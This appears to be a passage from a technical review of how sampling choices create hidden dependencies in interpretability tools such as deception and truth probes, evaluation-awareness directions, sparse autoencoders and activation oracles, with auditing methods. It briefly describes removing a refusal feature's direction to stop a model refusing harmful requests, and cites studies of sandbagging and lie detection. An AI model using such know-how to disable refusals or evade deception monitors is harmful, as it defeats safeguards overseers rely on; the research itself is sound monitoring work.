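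The choice of tokens also mattered in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of activation probes across 20 domains. The mean AUC was 0.952 for the final token and 0.885 for the highest-scoring token. Averaging over all tokens gave 0.853, while averaging over only the model's response gave 0.932. Most of the loss from averaging therefore seems to come from including the prompt, whose tokens come before the response and can't reflect it.

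The final token is not always the best choice. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 rules for combining a text's activations, using 17 concepts and three models. The best rule averaged an AUC of 0.780, against 0.764 for the final token. Easy concepts masked some of this gap, which was 0.042 to 0.113 on concepts of medium difficulty. Agarwal trained a new probe for each rule, so these differences measure how useful each rule is, not the effect of training a probe with one rule and using it with another.

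Agarwal also documents a sampler that did not do what its description suggested. One of the 19 rules was supposed to select tokens by their grammatical relations, but because of a parser fault it never found any and fell back to a plain average on every passage. Anyone who relied on the rule's name would have misunderstood what its probe was trained on.

### Wording that goes along with the label

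The wording of the training prompts can change the direction a researcher finds, even when the task texts are identical. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studies directions meant to measure *evaluation awareness*, or whether a model registers that it is being tested. Researchers often find such a direction by taking the difference between the model's average activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and its average activations on prompts that resemble ordinary use.

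Noël wrote six versions of each kind of wording, combined them into 36 pairs and put the same task texts into every pair. Directions from the same pair but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.3749.

A simplified formula explains why more task texts don't help:

w = c + (e − d)

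Here c is the part that reflects evaluation awareness, and e and d are the effects of the particular evaluation and deployment wordings. The task texts are the same on both sides, so their effects mostly cancel in the subtraction. The term e − d is the same for every task, so averaging over more tasks doesn't remove it. In Noël's experiments, the direction from a single task text had a similarity of 0.9925 to the direction from the full set.

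Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and the evaluation-awareness score was +0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another, although the pairs differed only in the wording for ordinary use. A study that used one pair could therefore report that larger models are more aware of being tested, or less aware, depending on the wording it chose, and readers couldn't tell this from the score.

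Noël also wrote 12 implementations that all matched the published description of the method. They differed in details such as whether they removed the beginning-of-sequence token before averaging, how they encoded line breaks and whether they shortened long prompts. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variation in the score, more than any other single factor and roughly ten times as much as which model was being measured.

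These directions are differences between averages, but trained probes can also pick up wording. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, taking the two classes from different datasets. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out examples from the same datasets but often collapsed on other collections of harmful requests. For example, a probe on Gemma-3-27B scored 99.4% on its own datasets, 1.2% on AdvBench and 0.0% on HarmBench.

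To find out what the probes had learned, they rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same sentence structure, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". They then paraphrased the harmless requests to change the structure as well. The table shows results on AdvBench for probes trained on it. An accurate probe should classify both versions as harmless.

| Target model | Accuracy on original data | Accuracy on harmless copies | Accuracy on paraphrased harmless copies |
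|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes classified about three quarters of the harmless copies as harmful, and changing the phrasing removed most of these errors. The probes had evidently learned to associate a style of request with harm. They also misclassified between 40% and 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

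A probe that has learned the template of its training samples can still do well on a new subject if the template stays the same. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography had an AUC of 1.0 on lies about science and history. All three subjects used the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template instead of anything specific to deception. Control tasks, which measure a probe's score when its labels are meaningless, can expose some regularities of this kind.

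### Truth probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) gave an early warning about truth probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Following earlier work, they trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of LLaMA 30B. The training statements covered several subjects but included very few negations.

The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, a subject left out of their training. On negated versions of these statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. A probe that ignored the negation would have scored about 18%, because it would have been wrong whenever it was right about the original statement. The probes did better than that, so they seem to have taken some account of negation, but not enough.

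Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on all the original datasets, including the scientific facts, plus 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on negated scientific facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. Either the missing negations were only part of the problem, or 550 examples on one subject were too few to fix it.

More recent work suggests that how well a probe generalizes from its training data depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes had an AUC near 0 on negated statements, meaning they ranked nearly all the false statements above the true ones. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers handled negation well.

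A possible explanation is that the early layers represent whether Paris and France belong together, without yet combining this with the word "not". An affirmative statement is true exactly when its terms belong together, so training only on affirmative statements can't distinguish the two properties. By the middle layers, the model has computed something closer to whether the statement is true. Both probes are trained without negated statements, but only the early-layer probe depends on their absence.

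This doesn't explain the older failure, since Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, where truth should have been easier to read. The model they probed may be part of the reason. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that more capable models represent truth more consistently when a statement is negated, and that truth probes generalise well overall. Negation is therefore less of a problem than it looked in 2023, at least for simple facts in capable models when the probe is applied at a suitable layer.

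Probes for lying have a similar problem, because lies can differ in what prompts them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes across several kinds of truth and lying. Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on, but one lying probe fell to about 0.28 on other kinds of truth. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so there is a direction that works for all of them, but the lying probe's narrower training data did not produce it.

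In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on prompted lies from 31 open models and on 13 models trained to state the opposite of what they believed. Every detector based on activations did much worse on the trained models. The mismatch between the detectors' training samples and these models' lies may be responsible, but trained lying could also leave a weaker trace in the activations. Training a probe on the activations of such models would help distinguish between these explanations.

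There is some evidence that the information deception probes need is present but mixed with features of the training source. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. Probes restricted to a few well-chosen components did nearly as well on new deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets.

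Choosing the right components is harder without test data. Yoo and Skapars had a language model judge, from the texts that scored highest and lowest on each component, whether the component seemed to reflect deception in general. Probing only the model's highest-rated components closed 78% of the gap on a dataset about insider trading, but only 25% on one about *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The components the ordinary probes weighted heavily seemed to represent surface features of the training source.

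### How a sparse autoencoder gets its training data

The sampler determines which activations a sparse autoencoder learns to represent, even though training uses no labels that the sampler could pair with the wrong wording. Typically, the code cuts a large text collection into pieces of a fixed length, runs the target model on them and saves the activations from one layer. It then shuffles activations from many texts together, so that no training batch consists mainly of neighbouring tokens from one document. The autoencoder does not receive an activation's position or source.

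A common training loss is the average, over these activations, of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation, the f's are the strengths of the features, and λ sets how strongly training discourages their use. Because the loss is an average, a feature's value depends both on how much it improves the reconstruction and on how often it does so.

Suppose a feature for refusing harmful requests removes 100 units of error on each token that involves a refusal. If one token in a million involves a refusal, the feature lowers the average loss by 0.0001. A feature that removes one unit of error on one token in 1,000 lowers the loss by 0.001, ten times as much, so training favours it when there is room for only one of the two. If one token in 1,000 involved a refusal, the refusal feature would lower the loss by 0.1, 100 times as much as the other feature, and training would favour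 the refusal feature instead. These numbers are invented, but the same trade-off applies to any autoencoder with a limited number of features.

### The first token and the length of the text

The beginning-of-sequence token can have an outsized effect on this average. In many language models, its activation has a much larger norm than those of other tokens and is the same in every text.

Suppose this activation is 50 times as long as the others, which vary around an average of zero. Its squared length is 2,500 times theirs. If the training texts are 128 tokens long, this one repeated vector accounts for about 95% of the variance in the training activations. An autoencoder could therefore score 95% on *explained variance*, a standard measure of reconstruction quality, by reconstructing that vector perfectly and learning nothing about any other token. With 1,024-token texts, the same autoencoder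 would score 71%. So two teams' scores may differ only because they treated the first token differently or used texts of different lengths.

Leaving the first token out of training fixes the score but puts that token outside the support of the training data. This matters if a user tests the autoencoder by replacing every activation in a text with its reconstruction and measuring how much worse the target model's predictions become. The autoencoder could reconstruct the first activation badly, and because many attention heads rely on that position, the target model might then predict poorly even if the autoencoder represents every other token well.

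The length of the training texts also sets the last position that the autoencoder learns from. If the texts are cut into pieces of 1,024 tokens, its training data contains no activations from position 5,000. Activations that late in a document may differ from earlier ones because they can draw on much more text. How much this harms the reconstruction has to be measured for each target model. The dilution that hid attacks from the averaging probe can't happen here, because an autoencoder reads one activation at a time.

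### Web text and chat data

The best direct evidence on the choice of training texts is *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024). They trained two sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a small chat model. One learned from the Pile, which is largely web text, and the other from LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Both had 32,768 features and trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. They put both datasets into the model's chat format, so differences in formatting could not explain the results.

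On the usual measure, the difference was modest.

| Training texts | Explained variance on chat data | Explained variance on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Chat data | 81.16% | 74.15% |
| Web text | 75.42% | 80.81% |

The difference was much larger in a test on one important concept, refusal. Earlier research had found a *refusal direction*, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Kissane and colleagues tried to rebuild this direction from as few features as possible. They needed more than 32 features from the autoencoder trained on web text to do better than a single feature from the one trained on chat data.

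Removing the single chat-data feature's direction from the model's activations stopped the model from refusing harmful requests slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself. The best web-text feature was less effective. It seemed to represent mentions of harm in general and activated on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", while the chat-data feature activated mostly at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal.

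Both autoencoders read the same layer of the same model, so lost information can't explain the difference. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in web text to justify using one of the 32,768 features, as in the calculation above. A wider autoencoder might include a feature for them, but Kissane and colleagues did not test one. They also trained only one autoencoder on each dataset for this model, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

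The training texts mattered more than which version of the model supplied the activations. An autoencoder trained on the base model (the version before chat training) with chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text. A user who checks only that an autoencoder was trained on the right model could therefore choose the worse one.

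*Domain-specific SAEs*, a post by Jacob Drori, compares ways of adapting an autoencoder for Gemma 2B to a particular subject. Fine-tuning a general autoencoder on texts about the subject, or training a new one on them from scratch, best preserved the model's predictions on such texts. A third method preserved them less well but found features that were rarer in web text and that human raters preferred in a blind test. The autoencoder that best preserves a model's predictions doesn't necessarily have the features a researcher would find most useful.

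### Feature descriptions written from the strongest activations

A common way to interpret a feature is to run the autoencoder on a large collection of texts, find the passages where the feature is most active, and have a person or a language model describe what those passages have in common. Choosing the texts is a second sampling step, which can create its own dependencies even if the autoencoder's training data was well chosen.

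Kissane and colleagues described the features of both autoencoders, including the one trained on web text, by looking at their strongest activations in about four million tokens of chat data. One feature of the web-text autoencoder was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry, and had no obvious connection to refusal. Its strongest activations in web text might have suggested a different description. The researchers call their investigation shallow and warn that their interpretations may be flawed.

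Even with the right texts, describing a feature from its 20 strongest examples ignores nearly all of the tokens on which it is active. Suppose a feature is active on 40,000 of the four million tokens. Its strength is about 9 on 200 of these, where the model is about to refuse a request, and about 1.5 on the other 39,800, which are ordinary polite apologies. The 20 strongest examples are all refusals, so the describer calls it a refusal feature.

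That description is accurate for high activations. But a user who treats any activation above zero as a sign of refusal will be right in only 200 of the 40,000 cases, or 0.5%. The apologies also contribute 97% of the feature's total activation, because there are so many of them. If the user removes the feature to study refusals, much of the effect on ordinary text may come from cases that the describer never looked at.

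Testing the feature's effect on the model doesn't necessarily correct the description. Kissane and colleagues measured how much removing their refusal feature reduced refusals on 100 harmful instructions. The result is good evidence that the feature's direction affects refusal. But the feature is most active on harmful instructions, so the test provides little information about what its weaker activations represent in ordinary conversations.

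## How can a hidden dependency be found?

A team can find hidden dependencies by listing the sampler's regularities, testing whether the tool depends on each one, and then checking how much of any lost accuracy comes from missing information. This is more reliable than waiting for strange answers, which will reveal few dependencies because a tool can answer an unfamiliar query as fluently as a familiar one.

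### Tabulate what the sampler produces

The search for a hidden dependency can begin before anyone queries the tool. The team runs the sampler 10,000 times and records each example's token positions, number of activations, layer, order, text length, question form and answer. It then marks every property that appears in all of the examples or in none. The team should record these properties from the finished examples, because code doesn't always do what its name suggests. In Agarwal's comparison of token rules, a table of selected tokens would have shown that the grammatical rule never selected any.

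If a property appears in none of 10,000 sampled examples, its true frequency could still be as high as 0.03% (at 95% confidence), or 300 examples in a million. Exceptions this rare can matter, since a few hundred prompts were enough to teach Tülu 3 who made it. After marking a property, the team can search the full training set for exceptions.

The team should also check properties in pairs. In the original oracle recipe, a third of the examples ask a yes/no classification question, and many others supply activations from only the middle of a text. Checking each property separately would not reveal that the two never occur together. Some rare pairs will be missing by chance, so the team should flag a missing pair only if it would expect at least ten examples of that pair if the two properties were unrelated. Such a pair would be missing by chance less than once in 20,000 times.

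The table can also show whether some property gives away the correct answer. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, checked for this in a test of features from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. In each trial, a language-model judge is shown five stretches of protein with certain positions marked. In four of them the marks show where one feature is active, and the judge has to pick out the fifth, the intruder. If the intruder's marks are random, a rule that uses only the marks finds it 80.4% of the time, because every genuine stretch has a mark at its centre. If the intruder's marks copy a real pattern from another stretch, the same rule scores 20.4%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to test whether a model saw benchmark questions during training, similarly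 requires comparing the probes with the strongest classifier that uses only surface differences between the two sets of texts.

Some conditions won't appear in the table because they belong to the software that runs the target model. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* reports that one implementation of attention changed the activations of Qwen3.6-27B, so that their cosine similarity with the reference activations was only 0.87 to 0.97. The model's generated text stayed the same, so the text would not have alerted a user to the change. The researchers used a different implementation throughout, so we don't know whether their oracle would have worked on the altered activations.

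### Change one property at a time

For each marked property, the team writes queries that break it and keep everything else the same. The team might leave out the baseline position, change the number of activations, shuffle their order, take activations from another layer or reword the question.

Keeping everything else the same takes some care. The restaurant decoder always receives the final token and four others. Leaving out the final token also reduces the number of activations from five to four, so a fall in accuracy could come from either change. Two more conditions separate them, as in this table of invented results:

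| Activations supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final token and four others | 80% |
| Final token and three others | 79% |
| Five others | 52% |
| Four others | 51% |

The number of activations barely matters here, but the final token matters a great deal.

Researchers sometimes run these variations for another purpose and then average the results, which hides the differences between them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, for example, averages its oracle's answers over both orders of the options. The difference between the answers in the two orders is also worth reporting, because it would measure any preference for the last option.

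*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* thoroughly tests one property of the training data, the layer that activations come from. The researchers gave four oracles activations from every layer of the target models, with 100 samples per layer, and asked them for secret words. Each oracle had trained on only three layers. Accuracy was high across a continuous range of layers, and the best trained layer came within three to five percentage points of the best layer overall. If the oracles had needed the exact layers they trained on, accuracy would have peaked at each one and fallen between them. Training on a layer also didn't ensure that an oracle could read it well, since accuracy on Qwen3.6-27B was 41% at one trained layer and only 6% at another.

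### How many queries a comparison needs

To compare two accuracies p₁ and p₂, the team needs roughly this many queries per condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 80% to 65%:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.2275) / 0.0225 ≈ 135

Detecting a fall from 80% to 50% takes about 36 queries per condition, while detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090. Published comparisons often use far fewer queries. In one test by Jakkli and colleagues, the oracle chose among four explanations for a change in the target model's reasoning. Over 15 questions, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the text of the same tokens. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 100 questions per condition.

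Testing many properties makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Lowering the level to 0.5% for each test brings that chance back to about 5%, but raises the number of queries required from 135 to about 230.

The formula also assumes that the queries are independent. In the secret-word test, accuracy varies about tenfold from one word to another, so 135 queries about five words provide much less information than one query about each of 135 words. If results for the same word have a correlation of 0.1 and each word has 27 queries, the variance is 1 + 26 × 0.1 = 3.6 times as large, and the 135 queries provide about as much information as 38 independent ones. Using the same words in both conditions removes much of this problem, although the result may not hold for other words.

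### Refit a small decoder on the altered input

A fall in accuracy alone doesn't show a dependency, because the altered query may contain less information. To measure that loss, the team trains a small probe or decoder on the altered queries, tests it on separate examples, and does the same for the original queries. Suppose the refitted decoder scores 80% with the final token and 72% without it. The restaurant decoder's accuracy fell by 28 points, so about 8 points come from lost information and 20 from the dependency. If the refitted decoder is weak, it will miss some of the available information and make the dependency look smaller than it is.

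A simple probe is often strong enough. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks, the oracles could usually match linear probes but never did significantly better.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows how misleading a result can be if the probe isn't refitted. Researchers often remove the direction a probe has found from a model's activations, then treat any drop in performance as evidence that the model needed the information. Jiang removed such directions from small models that tracked, for example, how deeply nested a sequence of brackets was. On the bracket task, one model lost close to a third of its accuracy, but a new probe trained on the altered activations scored 1.000, the same as the original probe.

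Jiang explains this with an activation that contains the same value y twice, h = (y, y). A probe that reads only the first number fails when someone sets that number to zero, but a refitted probe can read the second. The original probe depended on the first number even though the second number contained the same information.

A probe can fail because the information it reads has changed form or because that information is gone, and the two failures look the same to a user. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) uses new probes to tell them apart. In one experiment, probes trained on one version of a target model fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training the model. A linear map from the new activations to the old ones, fitted without labels, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases, so the information had survived in a different form. In another experiment,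 Dingeto trained the target model to make its activations resemble their own reconstructions. New probes also lost accuracy, so the information was gone.

The same comparison works for natural language autoencoders. In a synthetic setting where Dingeto knew what every activation contained, probes could recover certain facts 55% to 72% of the time, but the descriptions were correct about them only 15% to 26% of the time. Dingeto calls this a "readout gap" and uses "storage gap" for cases where the activation lacks the information. A readout gap can have causes other than the sampler, since a tool can also be poor at reading familiar queries. It is evidence of a dependency only if it widens when the team breaks a regularity.

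If the refitted probe also fails, that is only weak evidence that the information is missing. *Excess Separability* notes that a failed linear probe shows only that the property isn't linearly readable at that point in the model.

A refit needs labels, which an auditor may not have. An easier partial test is to give the oracle a list of possible answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* examined cases where none of 20 sampled answers named the secret word. Scoring 20 candidate words directly put the right word first in 23% to 30% of these cases, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. At least in those cases, the activations contained usable information that the oracle's free-text answers had missed.

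### Check that an explainer is reading the activations

An explainer can answer correctly without using the activations at all, so comparisons between queries need some further controls.

In a *swap test*, the team keeps the question and replaces the activations with some from a very different context. If the answer should change but doesn't, it probably came from the question or from the explainer's general knowledge. Another test, which Jakkli and colleagues recommend as a standard check, leaves out the activations altogether. Swapping avoids the problems caused by removing the activations or setting them to zero. An oracle that has always received activations in training may behave oddly without them, since such a query is outside its support, and zeros would make the injection formula divide by zero.

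Sometimes the result without activations can be worked out from the design of the test. In the secret-word task, an oracle without activations would get the same input for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time. The oracles in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* were right 17% to 65% of the time, so they must have used the activations.

AObench includes a stricter test called *Activation Sensitivity*, which takes activations from identical tokens that follow different earlier texts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. If they do, the oracle is using more than the identity of those tokens. But it may still be using text inversion, because attention carries information forward from the earlier text. Ruling this out requires giving the same entire text to two different target models, since a single model produces the same activations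 each time it reads the same text. Torrielli and colleagues' comparison of Taboo models met this condition.

A tool can fail this kind of test for several reasons. In the puzzle test by Jakkli and colleagues, which used identical snippets, the oracle reported missing information in 59% of the complete puzzles and never correctly identified what was missing from the incomplete ones. These answers were useless to an auditor, but only a refitted probe could show whether the activations contained more useful information.

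A text-only control gives the question and the original text to a language model that receives no activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* found that on some tasks, descriptions of activations add nothing to what a model can learn from the text. The control's result depends on how much text the model receives. When Jakkli and colleagues asked why the target model was about to revise its reasoning, a language model that saw only the tokens at the chosen positions got none of 181 answers right. It got 51 right when it also saw the user's prompt. Activations can contain information from all the earlier text, so the fairest control supplies all of it. Bauer and colleagues once trained such a model, and it did about as well as their oracle, though they consider the result too uncertain to be strong evidence.

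Natural language autoencoders need a different swap, one that replaces the reconstructor, because the reconstructor can learn to rely on the verbalizer's wording even when that wording is false. This happened in all five standard training runs in Dingeto's synthetic setting. Dingeto changed one claim at a time and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. With the original reconstructor, it got worse for 53% to 89% of claims in the affected parts of the descriptions. With a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output, it got worse for only 8% to 23%, though true claims still mattered. A high reconstruction score can therefore depend on using the two models together.

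### Include a case with a known answer

The controls so far test for answers that are right for the wrong reason. A *positive control* uses a case that should be easy to test whether the procedure can produce a right answer at all.

Jedryszek and Crook chose 20 features that each detect a single amino acid. Their judge should have found the intruder easily, but its accuracy was 0.17, slightly below the 0.20 expected from guessing. The code limited the judge to 16 tokens of output and could only read answers in a narrow format. With a limit of 512 tokens, accuracy rose to 0.97.

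| Judge | 16 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

Opus did well even with the short limit because it tended to reply with just a number, which the code could read. A team using only Opus might never have noticed the problem, while one using only Sonnet might have concluded that none of the features were interpretable. A negative control would not have helped, because the judge scored 0.17 in Jedryszek and Crook's trials with no right pattern to find, even with the longer limit, and it scored the same on the easy features with the short limit.

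The fault was in the test, not in the sampler used to train the autoencoder, but an undocumented limit in a test can hide a dependency or be mistaken for one. The researchers built the positive control only after an early pilot gave suspiciously uniform scores near chance.

A positive control supports only conclusions about similar cases. The 20 features showed that the judge could recognise amino acids, but not that it could recognise a feature's biological context. In 150 trials where the intruder and the genuine stretches had the same most common marked amino acid, the judge scored only 0.153. Similarly, an oracle that passes an easy test about sentiment could still be unable to detect deception.

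### Control tasks for probes

A probe can score well by exploiting its training data without finding the property it is meant to detect. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to check for this. The researcher replaces the real labels with random ones and trains an identical probe on them. Barez and colleagues give the definition of the resulting measure, *selectivity*:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

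*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows why the subtraction matters. One of its probes predicted an object's colour, and the right colour was among its top ten guesses 82.4% of the time. The control probe reached 88.2%. There were only about eight colours, so ten guesses could cover most of them whatever the activation contained. The same happened with all six models tested. On another task, predicting a word's category, Gemma probes scored at least 93% and their controls at most 20%.

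Ordinary random labels may not reveal that a probe depends on position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to test for this. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to a correct answer. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well by recognising position alone. One control assigns labels by position, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each activation's position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. The real probes outperformed the shuffled control in all 50 cases, and their average lead in AUC was 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B. They had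 therefore learned more than position, although they might still fail at positions that were not in their training data.

*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) reports controls that a popular method failed. The method uses a language model's representation of a word to predict properties that people associate with the concept, such as being an animal. High scores are supposed to show that the model has learned those properties. The table gives scores for one dataset, where 1 is perfect. The ceiling is the score when the method predicts a set of properties from itself.

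| Properties to predict | Score | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Real, but with random categories | 0.23 | not given |
| Shuffled | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Random noise | 0.01 | not given |

Abdelhalim and colleagues describe the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the real ones, but the numbers don't support this. The shuffled score does come fairly close to its own ceiling, so the structure of the dataset explains part of the method's success. The result for random categories is more damaging, because the researchers wanted to know how models represent relations such as a Labradoodle being a dog, and replacing these relations with random ones hardly changed the score. This may be because categories are only a small share of the properties, in which case scoring them separately would solve the problem.

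### Is agreement between samples enough?

Asking an oracle the same question several times and trusting the answers that recur does help, and one objection to all this work is that an auditor could do that instead. Bauer and colleagues used a filter that kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed. Out of 1,000 questions about secret words, this filter would keep about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and discard about 283 right ones.

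But agreement measures how much an answer varies, not whether it is correct. Suppose that leaving out the final token makes the restaurant decoder answer "No" with 90% probability, whatever the review. Then 93% of the time, at least eight of ten samples will be "No", so most of these answers will pass the filter. The secret-word results don't cover this case, because the oracle could already handle those queries fairly well.

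Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. For the Gemma-2-9B oracle in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, the average gap between agreement and accuracy was 61 percentage points at a temperature of 0.3 and 4 points at 1.75. A rule such as "eight out of ten" therefore can't be interpreted until someone has checked it against known answers.

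*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied cases where ordinary language models gave the same wrong answer every time. A detector based on agreement had an AUC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. This gap is largely a result of the study's design, because the researchers sorted the errors by whether the answers agreed. More worryingly, larger models made fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the consistent ones.

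They also found that different models seldom share these errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. A second tool can therefore be a better check than more samples from the first. But two oracles trained with the same sampler could easily have the same dependency, so the second tool should be trained with a different sampler. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) treat agreement among three language models as a sign that a description of a sparse autoencoder feature is reliable. They warn that this agreement may also reflect shared biases, so they add separate measures of how well each description fits.

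An auditor with only one tool can still check whether the tool's answers agree across different queries. If an answer stays the same when the auditor rewords the question, shuffles the activations and leaves out the baseline, it is unlikely to depend on the wording, the order of the activations or the presence of the baseline. The tool could still be giving a fixed default answer, so the auditor also needs a swap test to confirm that the answer changes when it should.

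## What can be changed in training to prevent it?

Once a team knows which regularity its tool depends on, it can change the sampler so that training includes queries without that regularity. The code change is usually short. Deciding what counts as a correct answer in the new examples is harder, because some of them no longer contain the information the question asks for.

### Leaving out the baseline

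In *baseline dropout*, the sampler leaves the baseline out of a random share of the examples. The two-input decoder from the first worked example shows how much this can help when its baseline input is set to zero wherever the baseline is missing.

| Training | Squared error with the baseline | Squared error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline always present | 0.074 | 0.678 |
| Missing from 20% of examples, one weight per input | 0.098 | 0.419 |
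| Missing from 50% of examples, one weight per input | 0.149 | 0.312 |
| Sometimes missing, decoder can switch formulas | 0.074 | 0.286 |

A decoder with one weight per input trades off accuracy with the baseline against accuracy without it. At 50% dropout, its error without the baseline is almost as low as possible, but its error with the baseline has doubled. A decoder that can switch formulas avoids this tradeoff if it can detect whether a query includes the baseline.

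An *absence marker* indicates to the tool that the baseline is missing. In an activation oracle's prompt, the marker could be the words "Baseline: none". A zero in the empty slot is less clear, since a real baseline can also be close to zero. Moving another token's activation into the slot would be worse, because the tool might treat that activation as the baseline.

Nobody seems to have published a test of baseline dropout on an activation oracle. The nearest evidence is that Barbero and colleagues trained small language models without a fixed first token, and the flexibility barely reduced their performance. But that token contained no information about the text, whereas the final token of a review contains a lot.

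The share of examples without the baseline also matters. If it is only 1%, training puts little pressure on the tool to learn a second formula. A team could start at 20%, which still leaves 800,000 of a million examples with the baseline, and raise the share if the tool does much worse than a refitted decoder.

### The sampler before and after

This is the restaurant decoder's original sampler in simplified code:

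```
function make_example(review):
    last = position of the final token
    positions = sort(4 random positions before last) + [last]
    activations = read(target_model, review, layer 18, positions)
    prompt = "Did the writer like the food?"
    return activations, prompt, review.answer
```

Every example has five activations from layer 18, includes the final token and asks one question in one wording. The revised sampler varies all of these:

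```
function make_example(review):
    last = position of the final token
    layer = random choice from [9, 18, 22, 27]
    count = random whole number from 1 to 8
    positions = sort(count random positions before last)

    baseline = "none"
    with probability 0.8:
        positions = positions + [last]
        baseline = "last activation"

    q = random choice from review.questions
    if q.answer_at > max(positions):
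        answer = "not present"
    else:
        answer = q.answer

    activations = read(target_model, review, layer, positions)
    prompt = "Layer: " + layer + ". Baseline: " + baseline + ". "
             + random choice from q.wordings
    return activations, prompt, answer
```

Here `answer_at` is the position where the review first reveals the answer, or infinity if it never does. If the review praises the food at token 60 and the latest activation comes from token 40, the activations can contain at most a guess about the praise, so the correct answer is "not present". Finding this position for every question probably takes more work than any other part of the change.

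The new sampler can also create a dependency. If every review eventually answers every question, "Not present" is never correct when the baseline is included, so the decoder could learn to treat a missing baseline as a reason not to answer. The team can prevent this by adding questions that a review never answers, such as one about the service when the review mentions only the food.

The team should tabulate the new sampler's output as well. If a review reveals the answer halfway through, only about 2.5% of the examples for that question will have the answer "not present", because most examples include the baseline and most of the others include at least one token from the second half. The table would also show that the activations are still always in reading order and that the baseline never appears alone. The team can keep these regularities if tests show that the decoder works without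 them.

### Varying positions, counts and layers

Sampling activations from random positions adds little computation, because the target model computes an activation at every position anyway. Karvonen and colleagues generate activations during training instead of storing them, so reading from new positions takes no extra storage. Varying the number of activations adds a little more computation, since shorter examples need padding to fit into a batch with longer ones. Grouping examples of similar length to reduce padding made their training about 30% faster. Varying text length can be much more demanding, as with the long prompts that made probe training 22 times as resource-intensive for Kramár and colleagues.

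More variety also leaves fewer examples of each kind. The revised sampler has 32 combinations of layer and count without the baseline, and a million examples would give each only about 6,250. Including a kind of query in training also doesn't guarantee good answers to it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) shows a sharp difference between two layers that were both included in training.

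*Multi-layer oracles* receive activations from several layers at once for each chosen token, whereas a standard oracle receives one layer per example. An independent researcher trained seven multi-layer oracles on much the same data as the original recipe and tested them on seven classification tasks left out of training.

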